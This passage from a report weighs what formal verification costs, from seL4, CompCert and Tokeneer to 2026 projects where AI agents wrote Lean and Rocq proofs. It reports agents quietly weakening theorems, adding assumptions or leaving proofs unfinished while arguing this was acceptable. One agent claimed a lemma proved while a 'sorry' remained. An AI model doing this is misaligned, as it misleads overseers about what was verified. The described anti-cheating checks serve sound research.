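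The large slowdown comes when a browser gives up its just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which turns the JavaScript in a web page into machine code while the page is running. To make the code fast, the compiler guesses each value's type from earlier runs, adds checks called guards in case a guess is wrong, and removes the guards that seem redundant. If it removes one that was needed, an attacker may be able to corrupt the browser's memory. *SafeJIT* (Ebner, 2026) cites a Microsoft finding that about 45% of the vulnerabilities reported in Chrome's JavaScript engine since 2019 involved the JIT compiler.

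Apple's Lockdown Mode therefore switches the JIT compiler off, except on sites that the user exempts, and so does the strictest security setting in Microsoft's Edge browser. Compute-heavy code then takes 1.5 to 10 times as long, or more, according to figures that Ebner cites. Mostly-text pages should slow down much less. Ebner instead proposes leaving the JIT compiler on and proving that the code it generates is safe, including where it has removed guards.

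### The performance tax in each case

In the table, "proof" means that the software has no extra checks, so any difference in speed comes from its design or from the use of proved facts. "Run time" means that a check, barrier or restriction operates while the program runs.

| Kind | Software | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | seL4 message, 2009 (fast path not yet proved) | OKL4 in assembly | 9% more cycles |
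| Proof | seL4 message, 2013 | Same OKL4 result | 9% fewer cycles |
| Proof | CompCert, 29 small programs | Optimized GCC | 26% more time |
| Proof | CompCert, six larger programs | Optimized GCC | 1% to 119% more time |
| Proof | CompCert, various programs | Unoptimized GCC | About half the time |
| Proof | Cogent file systems | Hand-written C | About 100% more processor load |
| Proof | seL4 compiled with proved facts | seL4 compiled normally | Up to 28% better performance |
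| Run time | Pointer authentication | Same code without it | About 1% more time |
| Run time | Stack canaries on all functions | Same code without them | 5% more time |
| Run time | LionsOS network traffic, with isolated modules | Linux | Less than half the processor load |
| Run time | Browser without JIT, heavy computation | Same browser with JIT | 50% to 900% more time, or higher |

If more computing can offset the slowdown, a program that takes 26% longer has a performance tax of 26% in Leike's terms. But a second processor can't always make up for slow code in a reactor controller that has to respond within a few milliseconds.

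The performance tax of verified software often depends on how much proof work people have done so far. Code compiled with CompCert runs slower than code compiled with GCC mainly because nobody has yet proved some of GCC's optimizations correct, and each new proof reduces the gap for every later user. The AI counterpart would be a model whose developers chose a weaker design because they could analyze it better. Their performance tax could also fall if they learned to analyze stronger designs, but their development tax would rise.

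A run-time check adds computation every time it runs, so the total grows with use. This is true of filters that screen an AI model's answers. Developers can reduce the total by checking only where the risk is high. Edge's middle security setting, for example, turns off the JIT compiler only on unfamiliar sites. Suppose those sites account for a tenth of a user's heavy computation and take five times as long to run without the compiler. The overall tax, calculated as for Leike's model that needs extra attempts on some tasks, is 0.1 × (5 − 1), or 40%, instead of the 400% it would be with the compiler off everywhere.

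## Experiments built to compare assured and ordinary development

Comparing development effort as directly as speed would require building the same program twice, once with the assurance work and once without, using teams of similar ability who record their hours. That means paying for a program nobody needs. In guidelines for testing formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software), Ferrari (2022) notes that empirical studies of them "are rare".

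The US National Security Agency (NSA) paid for one such experiment. *Producing More Reliable Software* (Widmaier, Smidts and Huang, 2000) describes how two companies received the same specification, funding and deadline for a badge reader, which opens a gate when someone swipes a valid card and types the right code. At least 99 of every 100 transactions had to run without a critical failure. The customer also planted two faults in the specification to see who would notice. One company followed a conventional process with a high maturity rating. The other used Specware, a tool that generates code from a mathematical specification. According to *Experiments Suggest High-Level Formal Models and Automated Code Synthesis Significantly Increase Dependability* (Green and Westfold, 2001), neither team knew the other existed.

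| Work | Conventional team (hours) | Formal team (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 83 | 178 |
| Design | 211 | 52 |
| Writing or generating code | 47 | 283 |
| Integration and testing | 36 | 36 |
| Management | 385 | 8 |
| Total | 762 | 557 |

The formal version took 0.73 times the total effort of the conventional one. But half of the conventional team's hours went into management, which was far too heavy for a program of 296 lines. Excluding management, the formal team worked 46% longer (549 hours against 377), partly because of a bug in Specware.

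The formal team found both planted faults, and its program completed 77% of test transactions without a critical failure, compared with 56% for the conventional team's program. Both fell far short of 99%. The formal team ran out of time before it could prove anything, so the experiment compares two ways of specifying and writing a program but doesn't measure the cost of proof. Because there was only one team on each side, the difference in results could also come from the people.

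### Tokeneer

James Widmaier, who worked on the badge reader study, was also one of the NSA staff behind Tokeneer, a better-known experiment. The NSA wanted to know whether a company could reach EAL5, the third-highest Common Criteria level, at a reasonable cost. It commissioned Praxis, a British firm specializing in high-assurance software, to rebuild part of an existing system that guards a secure room. The software checks a visitor's smartcard and fingerprint before unlocking the door.

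Praxis wrote a specification of about 100 pages in a mathematical notation and proved that it had the required security properties. Its programmers then wrote the core of the system in SPARK, a restricted programming language with tools for proof, and proved that the code was free of run-time errors such as writing past the end of a buffer. They also proved that the code had some of the required security properties. This is less than the seL4 team proved, because Praxis relied on review and testing for much of the link between the specification and the code.

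*Engineering the Tokeneer Enclave Protection Software* (Barnes, Chapman and colleagues, 2006) reports that the core had 9,939 lines of code and that the whole project took 260 person-days, or 38 lines per person-day. That is fast enough to fall within Eurocontrol's range for aircraft software whose failure would have minor effects, and it is more than twice the rate Koopman expects from good teams writing ordinary embedded software.

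The published rate of 38 lines a day needs two adjustments, which work in opposite directions. It includes 41.6 days spent on separate support software rather than the core. Without those days, the rate is about 45 lines a day. System testing took only 4% of the effort, partly because an outside firm did much of it, while 25% is normal for Praxis. At 25%, the project would have taken about 333 days, and the published rate would drop to 30 lines a day.

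Praxis built only the high-assurance version, but the support software offers a rough baseline. The same team wrote it to good ordinary standards, without the full method, at 88 lines a day. Each line of the core therefore took about twice as much effort. This ratio overstates the extra effort due to the method, because the core's figure includes management and requirements work for the whole project, and because the support software had a simpler job, mostly passing data to and from simulated devices.

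Independent testers simulated a year of use and found no errors in the core, only two omissions from the user manual. They concluded with 90% confidence that the software met the reliability target of 0.9999. After the NSA released the whole project to the public in 2008, other people examined it more closely. In *A Look at Zero-Defect Code* (2008), a reviewer who read a small part of the code "was not impressed". *Experiences in the Industrial use of Formal Methods* (Barnes, 2011) reports that reviewers and better tools had found five defects by 2011, of which two were harmless and three were potential security holes. Praxis would have caught one of the three if it had proved the remaining security properties.

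One defect per 2,000 lines is still a very good result, and Tokeneer is good evidence that specialists can produce such code at an ordinary price. It is less clear whether other companies could do the same. Barnes and colleagues write that the learning curve is steep for many organizations, and they leave open whether the process would scale to very large systems.

### A classroom experiment

Using students makes it cheaper to have many teams do the same task. In 2002 Ann Sobel and Michael Clarkson reported that students who had learned formal methods wrote better programs to simulate elevators. All six teams of these students wrote programs that passed a set of six tests, compared with five of the 11 other teams.

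Berry and Tichy (2003), in *Comments on "Formal Methods Application"*, thought the design could not support this conclusion. The formal students had volunteered for a harder course, so they may have been more able or more motivated from the start. They later answered 36% more questions correctly on an analytic exam than the average student in their final year, and Berry and Tichy doubted that the training alone could explain the difference. The formal students had also received more teaching. Nobody observed how the other teams worked, and some may have started coding without a plan. Six tests are also very few for something as intricate as scheduling elevators.

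In *Response to "Comments on 'Formal methods application'"*, Sobel and Clarkson (2003) defended the experiment as valid. They attributed many of the supposed faults to misunderstandings and others to the nature of educational experiments. Berry and Tichy accept that a university can't force students to take a course, but they recommend teaching everyone formal methods and then deciding at random, just before the task, who has to use them. They also recommend a supervised laboratory and a large number of automatically generated tests.

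Nobody recorded how long the teams took, which is the worst omission for the question of cost. Almost any sensible method can produce a correct small program given enough time, so the test results can't show whether formal methods saved or added effort.

### An AI agent that did both jobs

AI agents have made it much cheaper to do the same job twice. One agent can use a different method each time, and its software can log every minute of the work. Martin Rinard, a computer scientist at MIT, used this approach to compare two ways of assuring a compiler.

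Rinard's starting point was Axon, a compiler for a simple language resembling Fortran. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all of Axon's code and proofs in Lean in 34 days under his supervision. About 31,000 of Axon's 38,000 lines are theorems and their proofs. The agent spent most of its time searching for proofs, and Rinard did not examine the proved code. Other agents have since proved much larger systems correct.

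The compiler's main path from source program to machine code has a correctness proof, but its optimizations, which rewrite a program to run faster, do not. Each optimization produces a new version of the program and a certificate, a list of facts that should show the new version behaves like the old one. A checker examines the certificate, and the compiler discards the optimization if the check fails, so only the checker needs a proof. Computer scientists call this approach credible compilation or translation validation, and CompCert uses it for some hard tasks.

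For *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development*, Rinard removed Axon's optimizations, kept the checker, and had the agent build three optimizations both ways. The first removes code that can never run. The second extends the first to also remove assignments whose values are never read. The third, constant propagation, computes in advance any value already known when the program is compiled. In the table, "proved" means the optimization itself is proved correct for all inputs, and "checked" means the verified checker inspects each result. Agent time includes time spent interacting with Rinard.

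| Optimization | Version | Sessions | Agent time | Tokens generated | Lines of proof added | Rinard's prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachable code | Checked | 1 | 0 h 18 min | 0.49 million | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachable code | Proved | 8 | 5 h 58 min | 12.27 million | 4,348 | 21 |
| Unreachable code and dead assignments | Checked | 4 | 1 h 5 min | 1.86 million | 0 | 7 |
| Unreachable code and dead assignments | Proved | 14 | 8 h 11 min | 16.35 million | 8,158 | 37 |
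| Constant propagation | Checked | 3 | 1 h 10 min | 1.75 million | 0 | 15 |
| Constant propagation | Proved | 15 | 9 h 40 min | 17.86 million | 6,131 | 59 |

The proved versions took 19.9, 7.6 and 8.3 times as much agent time as the checked ones, and 25.0, 8.8 and 10.2 times as many tokens (the word fragments a language model produces).

### Removing unreachable code

The simplest of the three optimizations shows where the extra hours went. Take this program:

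```
1: go to 4
2: x = 5
3: print x
4: print y
```

Nothing ever reaches lines 2 and 3, so the optimizer can delete them. Line 4 then becomes line 2, and the jump has to change to match:

```
1: go to 2
2: print y
```

To prove the optimizer correct, the agent has to show that, for every program, the optimizer finds every reachable line and renumbers the jumps correctly. A certificate only has to cover this one program. It can record that the new line 1 corresponds to the old line 1 and the new line 2 to the old line 4. The checker then confirms that each step of the new program matches the old one, regardless of how the optimizer found the lines to delete.

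The checked version took the agent 18 minutes, one prompt and 42 new lines of code. Further work showed that the checker rejected correct certificates for programs containing an instruction that jumps to itself or a conditional jump that leads to the next line either way. Correcting this took another 81 minutes because the agent had to update the checker's proof.

The proved version took almost six hours. If we add the checker updates to the 18 minutes, the ratio for this optimization falls from 19.9 to 3.6. Rinard puts the ratios for all three optimizations between 3.5 and 4.3 when he counts such updates. He regards the updates as shared infrastructure, since every later optimization benefits from a more capable checker. Whether to count them is the same choice as whether to count seL4's proof tools.

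Even the lower ratios leave out the work of building the checker, because it already existed when the experiment began. In the original Axon project, the checker had about 1,000 lines of code and more than 4,500 lines of proof, about as much proof as the agent needed for removing unreachable code alone. If lines are a fair guide to effort, the checker would save as much work as it took to build by about the second optimization.

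### Easier tasks and slower algorithms

The agent repeatedly tried to make the task easier when it had to produce a proof. For unreachable code, it first replaced the dead lines with halt instructions, which avoided the renumbering. Then, instead of proving that its search was correct, it added a run-time check that skipped the optimization if the search had gone wrong. For dead assignments, it initially handled only three of the nine kinds, and treated an assignment as dead only if nothing in the program read that variable. Rinard had the agent remove these restrictions, which took several more sessions.

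He had seen the same problem in the original project. When a proof was difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the theorem, added assumptions to it, or left part of it unproved and argued that this was acceptable. Lean's kernel accepts a valid proof of a weakened theorem, so someone has to check that the theorem still states what the project needs.

The agent also chose slower algorithms because they were easier to reason about. Its first proved analysis of dead assignments went through the entire program repeatedly until nothing changed. When Rinard had it switch to an algorithm that revisits only the affected instructions, the analysis ran 35 to 393 times faster on the test programs. The new algorithm still had to finish with a full pass that was needed only for the proof.

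The checked versions have different running times because the compiler must check a certificate every time it applies an optimization. The table gives times in milliseconds for two of the 24 test programs, a small one and the one that took longest to compile.

| Optimization and program | Proved version | Checked: optimizing | Checked: making the certificate | Checked: checking it | Checked: total |
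|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant propagation, small | 5.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Constant propagation, slowest | 4,127 | 25 | 4 | 401 | 430 |
| Unreachable code and dead assignments, small | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 11.6 |
| Unreachable code and dead assignments, slowest | 607 | 4 | 136 | 396 | 536 |

Checking takes up most of the time in every checked case. Despite its slower algorithms, the proved optimizer is often faster once we include the certificates. On total time, proved constant propagation was faster for 13 of the 24 programs, and the proved version of the combined optimization for 23. A team that compiles small programs very often might therefore prefer to pay for the proof once. (These times affect only the programmer who is waiting for the compiler, not the speed of the compiled program.)

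### How far the ratios apply

The experiment had one supervisor and one AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, and all three optimizations were small. A better model might need far fewer hours for the proofs. But Rinard expects checking to keep its advantage, and he expects a wider gap for more complex optimizations, such as deciding which values to keep in the processor's registers. He wrote some of the first papers on credible compilation in 1999, so he has a stake in the method.

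The agent always built the checked version first. By the time it started on the proved version, Rinard already knew what the optimization had to do and where the difficulties were, which probably reduced the work needed for the proved version. A fairer design would have reversed the order for some of the optimizations.

The agent never built a version with no assurance at all, which is the biggest gap for estimating a cost multiplier. The ratios compare two kinds of assured software, so they can't be compared directly with seL4's multiplier of 2 to 10. About half of the optimization code in the original Axon produced certificates, which allows a very rough conversion. If effort were proportional to lines of code, an ordinary optimization would take about half as much work as a checked one, and the proved versions would have multipliers of about 15 to 40. These are probably too high, since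 an ordinary optimization would need more testing and review before anyone could trust it.

### When it is enough to check the results

Checking each of a program's results can take far less work than proving the program correct, because the program no longer has to be right in every case. An early Axon optimization assumed that a variable given a constant value inside a loop keeps that value throughout the loop, which is false if the loop assigns the variable two different constants. The agent could not have proved the optimization correct without first fixing this mistake. With the checker, the optimization could safely run on the many programs for which the assumption holds, and the compiler rejected its output on the others.

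The same freedom makes changes quick to make. The agent once took only minutes to write a new rule for assigning values to registers, which made some programs run up to 1.85 times as fast. No proof had to change, so Rinard could use the rule immediately. A similar change to a proved optimization would have meant repairing its proof, the kind of work that took the seL4 team months.

The method requires a precise definition of a correct result. Compilers have one, but it would be much harder to write one for most of what an AI system produces. The method also needs a safe fallback when a check fails. Axon can always use the unoptimized program, which is slower but correct. A flight controller whose next command fails a check still has to send some command, so its designers would need a simpler controller they trust to take over.

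## Case reports: systems whose proofs were written by AI agents

In Rinard's experiment, an agent spent six to ten hours proving each small optimization correct. In 2026, other researchers had agents verify complete systems, including an operating system kernel about three-quarters the length of seL4. Software logged most of what these agents did, so we know more about what their proofs cost than we do for most systems that people verified by hand. We still have weaker evidence for what the same software would cost without a proof, which we also need to calculate the multiplier.

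### The xv6 kernel

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, describe the verification of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system. Both work at MIT, and Kaashoek co-wrote xv6. They directed agents running in Claude Code, and the agents wrote the proofs in Rocq. The verified code is 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The Rocq files come to about 1.6 million lines, of which tools generated 331,166, for instance by translating the kernel's machine code into a form Rocq can read. The project took 102 days, including building a logical framework for reasoning about the hardware.

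The main theorem limits what the system can print on the console. If someone types "echo hello world", the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors, such as a failure to start the program because memory has run out. The theorem also covers several other commands, chains of commands, and files that have to survive a reboot. The agents had to prove a great deal about the kernel to get this result, since a fault in its memory management, scheduler or disk driver could corrupt the output. The theorem holds for every order in which eight processor cores might do their work and for a power cut at any moment. It applies to the machine code, so it doesn't depend on the compiler being correct.

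A system that hung forever without printing anything would still satisfy the theorem. The theorem also doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets, and the kernel may halt when it runs out of certain internal resources. Besides Rocq, the trusted base includes the official model of the RISC-V processor and the researchers' own models of shared memory, the disk and other devices.

The work exposed 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in a text-search program. It also exposed two in the processor model and the tool that translates it. One of the kernel bugs could make a processor run the wrong program. Processors keep recently used instructions in a small, fast memory called the instruction cache. When xv6 loaded a new program where an old one had been, it didn't make the processor discard the old instructions from this cache. The emulator people normally use to run xv6 doesn't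 reproduce this caching behavior, so tests on it could not have found the bug.

The researchers left xv6 almost unchanged, apart from fixing bugs and removing or changing a few features that help students debug. The seL4 team had changed its kernel many times to make the proof easier, and it was unclear whether anyone could afford to verify an existing kernel without making such changes.

### The SafeJIT engine

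SafeJIT is a JavaScript engine in which Ebner proposes to use proofs to keep just-in-time compilation safe. It is about the same size, at roughly 6,500 lines of C. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the engine and about 485,000 lines of Lean in four weeks. At Ebner's direction, an agent also wrote the paper from the project's files and session logs.

The theorem is that no JavaScript program can crash the engine. The engine never executes an illegal instruction, accesses memory it has no permission to use, or runs code that the processor might hold in an outdated version. The theorem covers all the machine code that the just-in-time compiler could generate, on two kinds of processor.

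SafeJIT's theorem doesn't guarantee correct answers, though. An engine that printed 5 for 2 + 2 or ran forever would satisfy it. This property is much weaker than the one the seL4 team proved, although it is the one attackers need to break. SafeJIT also handles only part of JavaScript and has no optimizing stage, where most bugs in commercial just-in-time compilers occur.

| | xv6 | SafeJIT |
|---|---|---|
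| Code | 6,657 lines | 6,476 lines |
| Proof files | 1,597,440 lines | about 485,000 lines |
| Calendar time | 102 days | 29 days |
| People directing | 2 | 1 |
| Prompts they wrote | 6,058 | 182 |
| Time the AI models ran | 2,153 hours, including waits for Rocq | 196 hours |
| Output tokens | 235 million | 71 million |
| Input tokens | 174.3 billion | 8.4 billion |

The xv6 project needed 33 times as many prompts. Its theorem is about correct behavior, the kernel does many things at once, and the researchers were building their framework as they went. Ebner then reused parts of that framework.

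Ebner puts SafeJIT's proof at about 75 times the size of its code, but that figure combines two proofs, one for each processor, and compares them with C code that they mostly share. The proof for RISC-V alone is about 41 times the size of the code it covers. That is still nearly double the ratio for seL4, whose theorem is stronger. Agents have less reason than people to keep proofs short, so the proof-to-code ratio is an even worse guide to cost for their proofs than for human ones.

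### Cheaper proofs, higher multiplier

xv6 existed long before anyone verified it, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich give no figure for the effort of writing it, so it has no multiplier. SafeJIT comes closer. Ebner began by asking an agent for "a simple javascript engine with a risc-v jit compiler", and the agent produced one in under two hours. The first verified version took about ten working days. At eight hours a day that is 80 hours against two, a multiplier of at least 40. For seL4, measured against its own code, the multiplier was 6 without the proof tools and 10 with them.

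Ten days is very little time for a proof of this kind, and the multiplier is high only because the code took far less. Suppose a program used to take 100 hours to write and 400 hours to prove correct. If AI cuts the writing to 1 hour and the proving to 20, the total falls from 500 hours to 21, but the multiplier rises from 5 to 21. Anyone who wants verified software is far better off, but skipping the proof now saves a larger share of the total time.

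The figure of 40 is probably too high, because the two hours cover only the first engine, which nobody would ship in that state. Before the proof work began, agents compared the engine's output with that of Node.js, a widely used JavaScript system, ran about 200 malformed or hostile programs on it, and fixed several faults as a result. Ebner doesn't report how long this took. If building and testing the engine took one working day, the multiplier would be about 10. Some of the ten days also seem to have been spent on ordinary programming, such as work on the memory allocator.

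The session logs provide a rough check. Apart from the two long verification sessions, the project used about 11 hours of model time, which included writing the first engine, a later safety review and some work on tools. The RISC-V verification session used 91 hours. Using all 11 hours as the baseline gives a multiplier of about 9, and using only the first two gives more than 45. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the 91 hours include writing features that the first engine lacked.

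A factor of 10 to 40 therefore seems reasonable for this engine, though the estimate comes from one project with a loosely recorded baseline. It is consistent with Rinard's result that a proved optimization took 8 to 20 times as much agent time as a checked one. Proving that SafeJIT gives correct answers would have raised the factor further.

Calendar time rose by the same factor. SafeJIT's increase was many times the 50% in Yudkowsky's proposition, but the delay was only about two weeks. Whether that matters depends on what a competitor could do in two weeks, and a competitor with the same agents could write a lot of unverified code.

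### The price in tokens and dollars

Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus rent for some cloud computers. Subscriptions have a flat price, so this doesn't show what a company paying by the token would have spent. The table below uses assumed prices of $25 per million output tokens, $5 per million new input tokens, and 50 cents per million cached input tokens, which the model has already processed and can reuse.

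| | xv6 | SafeJIT |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $5,880 | $1,780 |
| New input | $12,500 | $1,260 |
| Cached input | $85,900 | $4,070 |
| Total | $104,280 | $7,110 |

Cached input dominates because an agent sends the whole conversation with every request, even just to check whether one line of a proof now works. At these prices, the tokens provided by the xv6 subscriptions would have cost about 35 times as much as the subscriptions did, so providing the computing may have cost far more than the $3,000 the researchers paid. The xv6 logs are also missing about 9% of the sessions.

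SafeJIT's tokens come to about $1.10 per line of code and xv6's to about $16, compared with $362 for seL4, which included people's time. No one recorded the hours that people spent on xv6. If both researchers had worked on nothing else for 102 days, that would be 0.56 person-years, or about $78,000 at the rate behind seL4's $362. Adding it brings xv6 to about $27 a line, still less than a tenth of seL4's figure. (Two MIT professors would in fact cost more than that rate.)

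A published estimate for seL4 itself is much higher. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, count about 70,000 proof goals in its verification, or 140,000 including those that changed over the project's history. They multiply these counts by $12.60, an existing AI prover's average cost per problem on several benchmarks, and get $0.9–1.8 million in model fees. The 11 person-years spent on seL4's two correctness proofs would cost about $1.5 million at the rate used above, so on this estimate AI would save little or nothing.

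The estimate is probably far too high, because benchmark problems are usually meant to be difficult, while many of the goals in a software proof are routine. Even at the assumed token prices, agents verified xv6, a kernel of similar size, for between an eighth and a seventeenth of the sum. The estimate also depends almost entirely on the price per goal. Xu and colleagues report that their own agent, using a recent OpenAI model, solved every problem in a standard set of competition mathematics for an average of 17 cents each. At that price per goal, verifying seL4 would cost $12,000 to $24,000. This is probably too low because, like the first figure, it is based on a different kind of problem.

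The 17 cents reflects both a better model and a change in how the agent works. Most agents edit a proof as text. Every edit moves the lines below it, so the agent has to query the proof assistant again for the errors and remaining goals. The new agent edits a tree of proof steps, each stored with its own remaining goal. An agent built by Amazon incurred 2.3 to 4.7 times as much in fees on the problems that both could solve.

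*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends easy goals to an ordinary search program that needs no AI model, and reserves expensive reasoning for the few goals that block the rest. The system cost up to 30.9% less than the strongest alternative tested. Savings like these make proofs cheaper but not ordinary code, so they should lower the multiplier unless code keeps getting cheaper at the same rate.

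### Using proofs from a source nobody trusts

Language models can write usable proofs even though they often make confident mistakes, because a proof assistant's kernel mechanically checks every step, whoever wrote it. A model can guess, fail and try again thousands of times, and the kernel will accept only correct attempts. Similarly, anyone can check a completed sudoku without knowing how it was solved.

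Ordinary code has no such check, so someone who receives it from an unreliable author has to read it.

The most thorough test of this arrangement is Aria, presented in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026). The researchers deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about programs that share memory, on which the xv6 and SafeJIT proofs also rely. They kept the lemma statements and had an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 write new proofs, with no access to the internet or the old proofs. The agent proved every lemma in about 380 hours of model time, without help from an expert. Four out of five proofs succeeded on the first attempt, and the hardest took 28 of the 30 allowed retries. Earlier automatic provers for Rocq proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their test sets, most of which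 were easier.

An agent can still cheat in a few ways, and Aria's designers blocked each of them with a simple program. Aria rejects any file in which the agent has used Admitted, a Rocq command that accepts a theorem without proof and is meant for proofs to be finished later. It also rejects new axioms (statements assumed to be true) and checks that the agent has not dropped or altered a lemma. Lean has a similar placeholder called "sorry", and one of Ebner's agents reported a lemma as proved while a sorry was still in it. The agent caught this in the next step, but a person could also have found it without reading the proof, by having Lean list the theorem's assumptions.

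The model may have memorized the Iris proofs, which are public and could have been in its training data. Kan and colleagues report that the new proofs differ from the originals except where a lemma is so simple that only one proof is natural. Aria also proved all 72 lemmas they gave it from a part of Iris that nobody had yet translated into Lean. Versions of those lemmas exist in Rocq, though, so the ideas may still have been in the training data even if the Lean proofs were new.

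Aria is a bigger step for proof writing than for verification as a whole. Over more than a decade, Iris's designers had already chosen the definitions, decided which lemmas to state, and ordered them so that each follows from earlier ones. The size of the lemmas also affected how easy the work was for the agent. The Lean version splits the same mathematics into smaller lemmas, and Aria proved 90% of them at the first attempt, compared with 76% of the corresponding lemmas in Rocq.

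### Where people still had to work

In the xv6 and SafeJIT projects, people wrote no proofs and read few. They spent their time on what the proof assistant's kernel cannot check, starting with whether the theorem states the property they want.

Late in the xv6 project, the researchers asked an agent to confirm that all the remaining tasks were complete, expecting it to say yes. The agent replied that the proof that files survive a crash was unfinished. Rocq had already accepted a theorem about this, but the theorem was vacuous because it assumed that after every reboot the computer started with a fresh copy of the original disk rather than the disk as the crash had left it. Under that assumption, a crash cannot damage anything. An agent had recorded the assumption in a design document, in a long list of technical details, but the researchers had not read that far.

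SafeJIT's theorem had a similar weakness in its model of the hardware. The first version of the model left out instruction caches, so the proof did not cover the possibility that a processor might run outdated code. It also assumed that the operating system would always place the engine's memory below a certain address. SafeJIT stores addresses in 48 bits, but some systems can hand out longer ones. The engine would have truncated these and accessed the wrong memory.

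Both assumptions hid real bugs. SafeJIT called the operating system to clear the instruction cache but didn't check whether the call succeeded, so it would have continued even after a failure. Ebner found the two problems within minutes by asking an agent based on a different AI model how strong the safety claim was. After the agents corrected the hardware model, the existing proofs failed, and the failures showed which code had to change. The agent that wrote the original proofs had also written the hardware model, and had made the same mistakes in both.

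Kaashoek and Zeldovich tested their models more systematically. They ran 77 short programs on an emulator, a real processor board and a simulated chip, and checked whether the models allowed each result. They found 35 discrepancies. For example, their disk model carried out requests in order, but the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They corrected the model, and the proof of the disk driver had to be changed to match.

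People also had to choose the abstractions, the concepts in which a proof is expressed. When the agents started on xv6's file system, they wrote specifications about the individual bytes on the disk. These became so long and fragile that the agents could not finish the proofs. The researchers made them define files and directories first and state everything in those terms, and the agents then completed the proofs. In several other cases, an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting any closer to the goal, until the researchers discarded the work and started again with a more precise request. Three parts of the kernel proof took three attempts each.

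Ebner stepped in less often. Of about 180 prompts, 68 were some version of "Excellent work, please continue!" But on the fifth day he noticed that the agent was not using separation logic, a technique that lets a proof deal with one piece of memory at a time. About 28,000 lines of proof had to be converted. An agent left alone might have continued without it for weeks, and someone without Ebner's training would probably have missed the problem.

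### Repairing proofs after a change

When people wrote the proofs, keeping them up to date was a large part of the work. The xv6 proofs should be especially fragile because they are about machine code. Adding one line of C can shift the address of every function after it, and thousands of proof steps refer to those addresses.

Agents updated the proofs 26 times to match new versions of xv6. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could measure 25 of the updates. The median update took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, and together the 25 used 1.8% of the project's agent time. The longest took 12.2 hours because the programmers had added a check to the C code, which changed the specification as well as the addresses. The agents also wrote scripts that made later updates easier.

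The seL4 team had spent about a person-year on proof work for a single new feature, reply capabilities. Most of the changes to xv6 were smaller than that feature, so the comparison favors the agents. SafeJIT is better evidence about new features. Between 10 and 17 November, its agents added objects, a garbage collector (which reclaims unused memory), faster use of processor registers and a way to skip repeated checks in loops. They also extended the RISC-V proof to cover each addition.

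Changes to basic assumptions were harder. When the researchers adopted a more realistic model of how processor cores share memory, one agent spent about two days redesigning the proof for the disk cache and kept finding new flaws in its own plans. The researchers then had two other agents criticize the design. After about ten rounds over a few hours, the first agent finished the proof in two hours. Later, an agent translated the whole project from Rocq to Lean with much less supervision than the original work had needed. The Lean version was about half as long.

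Proof repair by agents weakens the old argument that verification suits only software that never changes. But people still have to work out a new specification when they change what the software is supposed to do. Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe revising existing specifications as the slowest part of the work, with each attempt taking about an hour and often revealing only one more problem.

### Accepting work without reading it

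Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, argues that verification, so far counted as extra work on top of writing the code, saves effort when AI agents are used. Agents produce work faster than anyone can read it, and some of it is wrong, so a project in which a person reviews everything can move only as fast as that person reads. If a proof checker can do the reviewing, one person can direct several agents and read only the statements of what they have proved.

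Hickey directed five agents for five weeks, using ordinary consumer subscriptions. They produced a verified compiler, over 320,000 lines of mathematics in Lean, and the design of a small processor that he submitted for manufacture. He reviewed no proofs. During the last five days, the only period for which he measured his time in detail, he was engaged for about 37 of 117 hours. The agents once worked for almost 21 hours without any instruction from him and added 12,310 lines of Lean.

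The argument changes the baseline from unchecked code to code that a person has carefully read. Unverified agent code costs almost nothing to produce, but using it adds a cost because someone has to find out whether it works. Verified code could be cheaper than carefully read code, which would put the multiplier below one.

A proof saves more reading when its theorem is short. In pure mathematics the saving can be enormous, because a statement of a few lines may need a proof of many thousands. For xv6 the saving is small. The kernel the agents verified is only 6,657 lines, and to know what they proved, someone has to understand the 4,627 lines of definitions that the main theorem depends on. That count excludes the official processor model, which is about 21,000 lines. About 3,000 of the 4,627 lines describe memory and devices and could be reused for other kernels, so a second project would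 have less to read. Reading xv6's code would also provide much less assurance than the proof does, since people had read and taught the code for years without noticing all of its bugs.

Hickey's project gives limited support to his claim about productivity. He is a specialist who spent years building proof systems, and he says his results don't show what other people could achieve. No one did the same work without verification for comparison. The processor is also unevenly verified. In the version he first submitted, designs checked in Lean supplied 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuits that each store one bit), and agents wrote the rest directly in a hardware language. The chip does not exist yet and is due for delivery in May 2027.

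He could not calculate a dollar cost from his records because subscriptions don't have a per-request price. He did once measure how much verification added to the cost of a task, and circulated a ratio within the project that seemed to show the overhead was small. He withdrew it the same day, after a second run gave a result that differed by a factor of 52. One of the three runs put the overhead between 10 and 100 times, the range he had just ruled out.

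## Direct measurements: what safety work costs in AI models

Researchers can also measure the alignment tax on existing AI models, and they have measured the performance tax many times. Much less is known about development effort and delay, because usually only the companies that build the models know what they spent.

### What safety training does to test scores

When OpenAI trained the first version of InstructGPT, its scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. According to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the team recovered most, but not all, of the loss by mixing some of the original training text into the new training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues at Anthropic with the first study of the effect, in 2021. They found that modest interventions, such as a prompt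 showing the model how to behave, did not harm the performance of large models.

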